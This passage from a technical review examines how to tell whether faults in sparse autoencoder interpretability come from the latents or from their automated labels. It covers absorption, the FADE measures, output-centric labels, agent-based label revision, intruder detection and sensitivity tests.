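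They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger one. On three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some parents did vanish at middle sizes and come back. This is the best evidence so far that splitting can be a temporary effect of dictionary size. The uniqueness proof does not cover the case behind absorption, where some combinations of features never occur. If "short" never occurs without an initial S, the dictionary $\{p,\ p + c\}$ is exact, is no larger than $\{p,\ c\}$, and activates fewer latents. Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for hierarchies, which requires a suitable sparsity setting. The first-letter study compared only two widths,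 too few to show whether Gemma's letter latents would recover in the same way.

For a single latent, the dispute matters less than it seems, because whether the latent is the right unit depends on the question. A comma latent can have an exactly correct label and be a sound unit for predicting where commas are, but it is the wrong unit for deciding whether the model has a general notion of punctuation.

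### Where the answer key runs out

All these tests need a concept whose true cases somebody can list. The first-letter task covers 26 such concepts, with one or two main latents each, so it checks at most about 50 of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary, or 0.3%. Letters are also an unusually hard case, because every latent for a particular word implies exactly one first letter and could absorb that letter's latent. Few other concepts have so many latents that could absorb them, so the absorption rate for letters may not predict the rate for, say, legal terms.

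Researchers have used artificial data, in which every feature is known, to count how many planted features an SAE recovers. But the directions in such data are usually perpendicular and co-occur in simple patterns that the experimenter chose, and real activations may have neither property. Nobody has a list of the inputs on which a latent whose best label is "actions performed by a subject or object" should fire. If it doesn't fire on an input that seems to fit the label, the cause could be absorption, or the input could fall outside a concept that the label describes badly.

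## Experiments that keep the unit and change the label

For most latents, nobody knows the correct label, but a researcher can still keep the latent and the test the same and try a different label. If the score rises, the old label was at fault. If every label scores badly, the problem is more likely to be the latent.

Neither result is enough to show whether the latent is sound. A new label can succeed because it describes a faulty latent exactly, as "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" does. Low scores are evidence against the latent only if the search for labels was thorough and a good label would have scored well.

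### Over-broad labels

On some tests, a better label scores only slightly higher. Bills and colleagues found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a broad label covering every "stop" also gets a high score. Suppose "stop" appears in 1% of passages, and a scorer uses each label to predict whether the unit fires on 50 passages where it does and 50 random ones where it does not. On average, only 0.5 of the 50 random passages contain "stop", so the scorer is right about 99.5% of the time with the broad label and 100% with the exact one. If all 50 of those passages contained "stop" in some other phrase, the broad label's score would drop to 50%, while the exact label's would stay at 100%.

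In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the label. To test recall, they collected sentences in which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label fitted. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50. The correlation between the labels' simulation scores and F1 scores was −0.1, though a sample with only high simulation scores would show a weak correlation anyway.

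Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect the model's answers. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons encode the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words did far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. Both selections came from the same network, so the useful neurons were there and the labels failed to identify them. The neurons were also poor units, because the researchers needed hundreds of them and found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. They also questioned whether English is a good medium for labels, since more than 30% of the labels contained the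 phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear exactly what they cover.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, made hard negatives part of the labelling procedure. They tried to falsify a label using sentences that don't activate the latent but resemble those that do. They wrote each label as a set of components and revised it through a tree of alternatives. This improved the labels, and the hard negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

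However, falsifying a label does not show whether the label or the unit is wrong. Latent 6510 fires on S-words but not on "short", so a sentence containing "short" is an ideal close negative. It falsifies the label "words starting with S", although the gap is in the latent. Labels with components raise a similar problem because they can list several unrelated triggers. A polysemantic latent can therefore get a good score, and a researcher has to look at the number of components to see that the unit is odd.

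### FADE's four measures

A label and a unit can disagree in several ways, which a single score combines. Puri and colleagues' framework, FADE, separates four of them, using a language model to write and rate the test texts.

*Clarity* measures whether the label is good enough to produce text that activates the unit. The model writes texts that express the label's concept, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them, $A_c$, with its activations on randomly drawn natural text, $A_n$:

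$$G = \left|\,2\cdot\frac{1}{|A_c|\,|A_n|}\sum_{a_c \in A_c}\sum_{a_n \in A_n}\mathbf{1}[a_c > a_n]\; - 1\,\right|$$

The double sum counts the pairs in which the written text activates the unit more strongly. $G$ is 0.8 if that happens in 90% of pairs and 0 if it happens in half. Because of the absolute value, a neuron also counts as clear if its activity falls when its concept is present.

*Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural text only, taken from the unit's highest activations and from lower percentiles. The model rates each text as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the researchers drop the "partly" cases.

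*Purity* uses the same ratings but looks for strong activations without the concept. It ranks the texts by activation and computes the average precision:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of texts above threshold $j$ that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts that lie above that threshold. A unit that fires strongly on unrelated texts scores low.

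*Faithfulness* concerns the output. The researchers multiply the unit's activity by various factors while the network continues random texts. If $R_i$ is the share of continuations that express the concept at factor $i$, and $R_0$ is the share with the unit set to zero, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max_i R_i - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Raising the share from 10% to at most 40% gives $0.3/0.9 = 0.33$. The measure misses units whose role is to suppress a concept.

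Puri and colleagues illustrate the patterns with four units:

| Unit | What the scores show | Their diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 128, labelled "belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The unit fires on "under someone's belt", so the label is not specific enough |
| 1776, fires on "each" | Lower clarity and purity | The unit also fires on many unrelated words |
| 7657 | Low purity | The label gives the main concept, but the unit is polysemantic |
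| 10647 | Low responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad |

The belt case shows why texts written by a model can give different results from natural texts. Many of the natural texts were chosen because they strongly activate the unit, so "belt" appears in them mostly as part of the idiom. A model asked to write about belts will probably mention trousers and car seats, which do not activate the unit.

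Purity is low for both the polysemantic unit and the over-broad label, so low purity alone isn't enough to tell whether the unit or the label is wrong. Even for unit 7657, the diagnosis depends on whether a unit may represent more than one concept. FADE accepts labels that list unrelated topics, so a longer label could raise the purity, but someone who requires one concept per unit would blame the unit.

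The framework is more useful for comparing labels of the same units. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues varied the explainer, the number of activating passages it saw, the labelling method and the dictionary. These are averages over 1,000 randomly chosen latents from one layer:

| What varied | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
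| Explainer: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Explainer: GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 5 passages | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 50 passages | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 16K latents, Neuronpedia's labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16K latents, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65K latents, Neuronpedia's labels | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65K latents, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

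The smallest explainer often failed to follow the required answer format, so its low scores are clearly a labelling fault. Among capable explainers the gains are small, and using ten times as many passages adds only 0.02 to 0.04 on the first three measures. We would expect this plateau if the remaining failures lay in the units, but also if every explainer missed the same things because they all read only strongly activating passages.

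The wider dictionary scored worse with both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues suggest that its latents stand for finer concepts, which are harder to put into words. Another possible explanation is that wider dictionaries have more absorption, which would make the latents themselves worse. If wording were the whole problem, better labels should narrow the gap between the dictionaries. The new labels reduced the gap in clarity from 0.14 to 0.11, but the gap in responsiveness grew from 0.03 to 0.07, so the comparison doesn't favor either explanation.

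### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

Faithfulness hardly differed among the capable explainers. One likely reason is that these labels all describe the text that activates a latent, while faithfulness depends on how the latent affects the output. In a separate comparison, labels based on the words each latent promotes raised faithfulness from 0.21 to 0.29 but lowered clarity from 0.57 to 0.38.

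*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a latent whose label needs to cover both what activates it and how it affects the output. The latent fires mainly on sentences about business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

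They compare three sources of evidence for labels. The usual one is the set of passages that activate the unit most. A cheaper one, which they call VocabProj, needs no passages at all. It multiplies the unit's direction $v$, after normalisation, by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each word in its vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

The highest and lowest entries of $w$ show which tokens the unit promotes and suppresses, and an explainer turns the list of tokens into a label. The third method, TokenChange, holds the unit at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens gain or lose the most.

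Gur-Arieh and colleagues test the labels on inputs and outputs separately. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passes if the first group has the higher mean activation. For the output test, they amplify the unit while the model continues openings such as "I think", then do the same with two random units. A judge model picks which of the three sets of texts best matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. In one group of Gemma 2 SAEs, labels from activating passages passed the output test 49.2% of the time and VocabProj labels 56.5%, but labels from passages were usually better on the input test. Labels that combined all the evidence beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests for Gemma 2.

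A failed output test can therefore mean that a sound unit has the wrong kind of label. Passing both tests is weaker evidence about the unit, because a combined label can pass each test with a different half. The halves happen to fit together in the case of business and war. When they do not, either nobody has found the link between them or the encoder and decoder serve different purposes, as in the latent for "short" that also carries the initial S. The input test is also lenient because it records only the highest activation in each sentence. A sentence written for "words starting with S" will contain several such words, so the test would miss that latent 6510 does not activate on "short".

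Labels based on outputs can also show that a latent was wrongly judged dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to find the first known inputs that activate some Gemma 2 latents.

Some labelling pipelines now use both kinds of evidence. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which studies models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, gives the explainer the passages that most strongly activate a latent, some random passages, and the ten tokens that the latent most promotes and most suppresses. Labels for outputs take the form "Say X" or "Don't Say X". The explainer also rates its confidence and may answer "Uninterpretable" when it finds no consistent pattern. This lets it avoid inventing a label, but an "Uninterpretable" latent may still have a pattern that the explainer missed.

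### Searching for a label that works

Failure to find a better label is more informative after a more persistent search. *SAEExplainer*, which found the Dart label, also traced a latent to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases, text written from the new label activated the latent more strongly than any passage recorded on Neuronpedia. This shows that each label describes a real trigger, though the latent may have others.

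*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language-model agent propose several explanations for each latent, design experiments to test them, and revise them based on the results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop. For each candidate label, its agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 matched prompts that should not. The agent ranks the labels on seven measures and revises them where they are weakest.

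One latent in Gemma 2 started with a label about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The latent fires on informal French, and all four revised labels reflected this and ranked above the original. For another latent, the leading candidates were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies". Neither ranked clearly first, and the agent flagged the latent as polysemantic. That is a reasonable guess, though an untried label might cover both groups of text.

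Across larger samples, a revised label ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that when the original label still ranks first, the latent is typically poorly defined or polysemantic. But the original ranked first for 37% of latents with GPT-4o mini and 17% with Claude, and the quality of a latent cannot depend on which model labels it. Although the samples differed (1,600 and 60 latents, respectively), GPT-4o mini probably missed better labels for some latents.

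The win rates also overstate the benefit of revision, because each original label competed with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and noise decided the ranking, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The French latent is better evidence that revision helps, because its new labels name a property that the old one left out.

### An agent, human experts and a possible ceiling

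In a project for the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked whether better labelling could still raise scores or whether the latents now limited them. They began with the first 50 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Delphi, the open-source library that implements the detection and fuzzing tests, labelled each one. They compared these labels with human-written ones and judged them on five criteria, including whether the label covers most of the latent's activity, has clear boundaries and states any clear effect on the output.

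Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed:

| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Latent 20: the label listed tokens and missed a paragraph-break pattern |
| Described inputs when the latent matters for outputs | 7 | Latent 11: it anticipates a next token related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Latent 36: "short substrings", when it fires on tokens ending in "u" |
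| Unclear or too long | 3 | Latent 44: 89 words listing markers of days and times in event announcements |

With only 50 latents, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. All four types in the classification are faults of labels, so no failure could have been classified as a fault of the latent.

They then built an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, to fix these faults. The agent could write texts to confirm or refute a hypothesis, compare matched pairs, sample weak activations, inspect the tokens that a latent promotes, and amplify the latent while the model wrote. Human interpretability researchers also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all three sets of labels on 27 latents. The embedding score compares numerical representations of the label and of each passage, so it needs no scorer to apply the label.

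| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 latents |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 latents |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 latent |

Parkhamchuk and Payne read this as weak evidence that the latents themselves limit the scores, through splitting, absorption and polysemanticity. More effort did not raise the scores, and the agent's scores correlated with Delphi's at 0.81, as one would expect if some latents are harder to label. The best score from any source was also lower for latents less tied to one token, averaging 91.6% for the five that got at least half of their activation from a single token and 76.7% for the five that got less than a tenth. They also found that strong activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than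 98% of the total, look much noisier.

The human labels scored 16 points worse than Delphi's, which suggests a different explanation. If the latents limited the scores, careful labels should have scored about as well as Delphi's. One latent fires on "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Both labels describe the same latent, so the latent cannot explain the difference. The extra phrases cannot explain it either. A reader who applied the human label correctly would still pick out every passage with "so far", so the scorer must have misapplied the label.

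The other scores support this. On the embedding measure, the human labels were only 1.6 points behind Delphi's, but on detection and fuzzing, where the scorer has to apply the label, they were 27 and 20 points behind. For latent 7, the human label scored 30.5% on detection. An uninformative label would have scored about 50%, so the scorer apparently applied this one in reverse. For latent 11, the human label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of inputs scored 85.5%. The human label correctly described an effect on the output, but detection tests labels only on inputs, so this could not raise its score.

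The agreement between the agent and Delphi is weak evidence too, because the two searches were not independent. As the researchers revised its instructions, the agent moved towards Delphi's style, which scored better. On latent 7 it tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points and did not investigate further. It rarely used steering, which could not improve its score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the highest achievable score. A sound latent for an abstract topic would also fire on many different words, so the fall in scores for diffuse latents does not show that those latents are bad.

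The noisy weak activations are then the best evidence against the latents, because they do not depend on the scorer. But the researchers judged the noise by eye, and activations can look noisy because nobody has spotted the pattern. A fairer test of the ceiling would have people apply the human labels to unseen passages. If they also scored only 60%, the problem would be in the labels or the latents, whereas a score of 90% would mean that the language model doing the scoring had caused the low scores.

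### When people may blame the latent

Kim and colleagues let their judges attribute a failure to the latent instead of the label, an option missing from Parkhamchuk and Payne's categories. Three researchers with experience of SAEs examined latents from the team's Gemma 2 9B dictionary. For each latent, they saw 20 activating passages and labels from three explainers. They could decide that the latent was well explained, that the labels missed a surface pattern or a context, or that the latent had "noisy activation", meaning that its passages had nothing coherent in common. They could also mark two latents as an arbitrary split. A classifier then extended each researcher's verdicts to all 16,384 latents.

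All three found about half of the latents well explained, and they attributed between 84% and 90% of the failures to the SAE. But the classifier produced nearly all of those verdicts, and it was unreliable. The experts' own verdicts had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the categories, against a reference set that one of the paper's authors had prepared with a language model's help. The classifier's verdicts scored only 0.23 to 0.29. In the verdicts they gave by hand, leaving out splits, the experts still blamed the latent more often than the labels, by 61 to 20. However, the system chose those latents for inspection partly because they were ambiguous, so the ratio can't be generalized to the whole dictionary.

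An expert who judges a latent's activation to be noisy is also inferring a bad unit from failed labels, but by eye, and can make the same mistake. One expert read that latent 10361 was about something "missing", found few matches in its passages, and marked its labels as needing revision. On a closer look, the expert saw that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and decided that the labels had been right. Another expert said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings. A sound latent looks noisy when the reader overlooks the surface pattern it responds to.

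When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, the procedure recognised only 10% of the latents labelled noisy in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognised 67% to 87%. Relying on scores can therefore mean rejecting sound latents that score low, as the "so far" case would suggest, and accepting noisy ones that score well.

### One label for many latents

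A label can also be accurate for its own latent and fit many others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand for a study of circuits. The latents came from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appears on 101 latents, and 82% of latents share their label with at least one other.

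McCann measures how much a label narrows down the identity of a latent. Picking one latent out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and if $n_a$ latents have the label $a$, the label supplies

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

For these latents, that is $9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65$ bits, or 70% of the maximum. The missing 2.85 bits mean that someone who has read a label is, on average, as uncertain as if about seven latents remained ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$). The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for $\frac{101}{722}\log_2 101 \approx 0.93$ of those bits, about a third.

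Part of this loss is harmless, because a researcher normally knows which model and layer a latent comes from. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 sites in the two networks, an average of five or six per site. Nearly all of the most common labels also concern grammatical number or gender, so the collection is probably more repetitive than a random sample. But some latents at the same site also share a label. Ten latents at one site are labelled "she", and nine at another are labelled "he".

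Detection cannot reveal a collision, because it tests each latent separately. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which tests whether a label can tell its latent apart from similar ones. For a latent $f$, take the $k$ latents whose firing overlaps most with it, measured by intersection over union, and call this set $D(f)$. For each neighbour $g$, find texts $t^+$ on which $f$ fires and $g$ does not, and texts $t^-$ on which $g$ fires and $f$ does not. A judge model $J$ reads the label $E(f)$ and estimates how likely $f$ is to fire on each text:

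$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\left[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\right]$$

A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the procedure takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, and McCann has not yet run it. A correction that takes less compute divides the detection score by the number of latents that share the label, which would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. That correction depends on exact wording, so renaming half of those latents "nouns in the plural" would double their scores even though the new label is no more informative.

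A collision, like a low score, can come from a wrong label or a wrong unit. Suppose two latents share the label "plural nouns" and both have discrimination scores of about 0.5. If one fires on plurals in scientific writing and the other on plurals in recipes, the label is too coarse, and changing the first latent's label to "plural nouns in scientific writing" would raise its score towards 1. Alternatively, the SAE may have divided plural nouns arbitrarily, so that one latent fires on "dogs", "tables" and "ideas" and the other on "cats", "chairs" and "plans". In that case, only a list of words would raise the score, and the list would hide the fault in the SAE's dictionary.

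The experts' notes show that at least some of the collisions come from coarse labels. The experts describe some "plural nouns" latents as active in algebra, in scientific contexts or in several languages, and others as predicting "are" or "were". Of the 70 latents with such notes, 39 have a note that qualifies the label with words like "mostly" or "except", though an "except" could equally be a sign of absorption.

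Discrimination scoring may also miss the arbitrary splits. Two latents that divide plural nouns between them never fire on the same token. If researchers record firing token by token, the two latents' overlap is zero and neither counts as the other's neighbour. The same applies to latent 6510 and the latent for "short". Choosing neighbours by the similarity of their decoder directions would help. Kim and colleagues selected pairs this way, and an expert found the "sta" and "state" latents among them.

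## Measurements that use no label

A latent can score badly because of its label or scorer, as apparently happened with the human label for "so far". Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the label and working directly with the passages that activate the latent. They can test whether a reader sees what those passages have in common, or whether new passages of the same kind also activate the latent.

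### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose adapted a task from research on topic models, which group words by subject. In the original task, people looked for the word that did not belong in a group. Intruder detection uses passages instead:

1. Sort the latent's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups, and pick one group at random.
2. Draw four passages of 32 tokens from that group and mark the tokens on which the latent fires.
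3. Draw a fifth passage, the intruder, which activates some other latent but not this one. Mark random tokens in it, about as many as in the other four.
4. Show the five passages in a numbered list and ask a person or a language model to name the intruder.

A latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten groups, and random guessing would score 20%. If the marked text is a weight such as "2000 kg" or "10 tons" in four passages and "dog" in the fifth, the fifth is obviously the odd one out, even if no one has written the label "units of measurement".

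Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, using SAEs for SmolLM2 135M. In the first version of their paper, they answered 65% of trials correctly across 56 latents. The published version covers 105 latents, with 64% correct overall and 78% for the most strongly activating tenth. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5 (0.85 in the first version), so a capable language model can replace a person to rank latents. Llama 3.1 8B was too weak, finding the intruder only 27% of the time.

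The human score for any one latent is rough because it usually comes from only 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

Fuzzing and detection scores both depend on a label. The human scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores and at 0.48 with detection scores, so a low fuzzing score is better evidence of an incoherent latent than a low detection score. Part of the difference may come from the format, since fuzzing and intruder detection both mark individual tokens and detection does not.

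A high score does not prove that a latent has a single meaning. Suppose a latent fires equally often on two unrelated topics, and a perfect judge sorts the passages by topic. In one trial out of eight, all four activating passages share a topic and the intruder stands out. In three out of eight, they split two and two, and the intruder is the only passage without a partner. In the other half, they split three and one, so two passages stand alone and the judge has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is

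$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

With three unrelated topics it is still 56%.

Drawing all four passages from the same tenth can also hide a change of meaning. If a latent's strong activations concern dogs and its weak ones concern Tuesdays, most trials will still look coherent. Paulo and Belrose checked for this with trials in which all five passages activate the latent and the intruder differs only in activation strength. When one of the weakest passages was placed among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. They concluded that most latents do not represent a single concept as simply present or absent. With one strong passage among four weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13%, which is below chance. The judge may have taken the strong passage as the clearest example and chosen a vaguer one as the intruder.

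Whether neurons look like good units can depend on the range of activations tested. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the latents of a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a test from *Interpretability Evals for Dictionary Learning* (Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly), which they treat as a measure of how well a judge can tell units apart by their activations. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the whole range.

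### Replacing the judge with an embedding model

Intruder detection needs a capable language model for every trial. *Example embedding scoring* uses a much smaller embedding model, which gives similar passages similar vectors. Paulo and Belrose take one activating passage $q^+$ and compare it with other activating passages $e_i^+$ and with silent ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q^+, e_i^-)$$

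They compute the same kind of difference for a silent passage and combine many such comparisons into a score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

In the first version, this score had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder detection, against 0.84 for a language model doing the intruder task. Paulo and Belrose suspected the embedding model did not process the marks around the activating tokens correctly. For the published version, they trained a larger embedding model on the task, and the correlation rose to 0.78, close to the language model's 0.75 on the new sample.

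That improvement depends indirectly on labels. The training set consisted of about 300 latents whose labels scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, and the new embedding score correlates most strongly with fuzzing, at 0.87. Because the embedding model learned similarity from latents that were easy to label, it may score coherent latents too low when they are hard to describe, which is where a label-free test would be most useful.

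The choice of embedding model also affects scores for images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) examines a score that averages the similarity between the images that activate a latent. For the same SAEs, the score was always highest with the image encoder CLIP, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3. The average similarity between arbitrary images follows the same order (0.52, 0.33 and 0.07), so CLIP makes every latent look more coherent. Paulo and Belrose's formula largely avoids this problem because it subtracts the similarity to passages that don't activate the latent.

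Filus and Pokuciński's alternative needs no outside encoder. It takes pairs of images that activate a latent and measures how many other active latents the two images share. A latent for bird wings would score well because beaks and feathers usually appear in the same images. But a latent that reliably detects the colour red could score badly, because it would activate on fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets, which share little else.

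### What an intruder judge notices

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried intruder detection on a model that predicts protein structure, using stretches of 33 amino acids as the passages. In an early pilot, every latent scored close to chance. They then tested 20 latents known to be good, each of which tracks one kind of amino acid, and these scored only 17%. The judge's answers were limited to 16 tokens, and the program that read them could not handle answers that had been cut short. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, the same latents scored 97%. Without the 20 known cases, this fault in the test would have looked like a dictionary full of incoherent latents.

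Marks can also make the task too easy. Jedryszek and Crook centred each activating stretch on its strongest activation, so the middle amino acid always had a mark. When they marked random positions in the intruder, simply choosing the stretch with an unmarked middle identified the intruder 80% of the time. They fixed this by copying the marks from another real stretch for the same latent, which reduced that rule's accuracy to chance. Paulo and Belrose's intruders also have marks on random tokens, so their scores may be too high for the same reason, though the size of the effect would depend on how predictable the positions of the real marks are.

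Even with the better marks, the judge mostly detected similarity in which amino acids were marked. Across 5,640 trials on 141 latents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 34% of the time. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids had marks was right 36% of the time. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched the others', the judge did no better than guessing. The prompt's instruction to consider the identity of the amino acids first probably strengthened this tendency. A latent that responds to a structural context shared by several amino acids could therefore appear incoherent in this test.

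Intruder detection also cannot reveal instances of a concept on which a latent fails to fire, because the four examples all come from inputs that activate it. Two latents that passed Jedryszek and Crook's test differ greatly in coverage. One fires on 98% of all tryptophans, while the other fires only on glutamates, and on just 0.4% of them. The second latent may respond to a special, unidentified context, or it may cover an arbitrary fragment of a broader concept.

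### Testing sensitivity with new text

Tian and colleagues look for missed cases by having a language model imitate a latent's activating passages. They proceed as follows:

1. Search 2 million tokens for places where the latent fires, and keep 15 excerpts. Ten come from the strongest activations and five from a sample weighted by strength. Each excerpt includes the ten tokens before and after the activating one.
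2. Give the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for new texts that keep whatever the excerpts share and vary only in the ways they vary. The prompt contains no label.
3. Run ten new texts through the model and the SAE. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share on which it fires.

In early trials, adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the labels were too general. The excerpts are more specific. In one case, they all include the word "resource" in code or technical writing, and so do the new texts. A label such as "programming terms" would have omitted that key word.

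The main experiment used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 had at most 0.2. Sensitivity and label score were only weakly correlated (0.24). Absorption is one possible cause of low sensitivity, but the test does not identify the cause.

To check whether the imitations were poor, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's real excerpts without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 imitations that had failed to activate their latent, the annotators judged 79% indistinguishable from the excerpts and only one unrelated. They judged 83% of 24 real activating texts indistinguishable too, and rated all 16 texts written for other latents weakly related or unrelated. With samples this small, the true gap between imitations and real texts could be as large as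 20 points. Still, obviously poor imitations cannot explain most of the failures.

Of the eight latents with a good label score and a sensitivity of zero, three may instead have failed because the new texts had no context before the words meant to activate the latent.

The test is better at finding large gaps than small ones. Suppose a latent fires on every S-word except one that makes up 2% of S-word occurrences. Ten imitations, each with one S-word, have only an 18% chance of including the exception, and including it once would lower the sensitivity only to 0.9. A latent can therefore have high sensitivity despite the kind of gap found in latent 6510. A latent that fires on nearly everything can also have high sensitivity, because the test never checks whether it stays inactive on unrelated text.

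### Wider dictionaries and more active latents

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of smaller SAE, including the Matryoshka type, and it remained when they adjusted for how often latents fire. Wider SAEs look better on some other measures, such as how cleanly they separate labelled concepts (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*). Splitting and absorption could produce both the lower sensitivity and the cleaner separation, since narrower latents mix fewer concepts but miss more cases of each.

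Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a different cause in TopK SAEs. They measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. On GPT-2, they varied the SAE's width and the number of active latents, $k$, separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rarer latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width made almost no difference. With a higher $k$, more latents are close to the activation cutoff, so a small change in wording can move one below it. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, the last active position, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

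These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowers sensitivity and that more active latents raise it slightly, but the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues' widest GPT-2 dictionary had 12,288 latents, far fewer than the SAEs for which Tian and colleagues saw the clearest decline had. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before passing them to the SAE, although it was trained to reconstruct single tokens. Their "rare" latents fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, whereas the average latent in the million-latent Gemma SAE fires on about 0.01% of tokens. Their explanation may hold for TopK SAEs used in this way, but it does not refute Tian and colleagues' result for large dictionaries.

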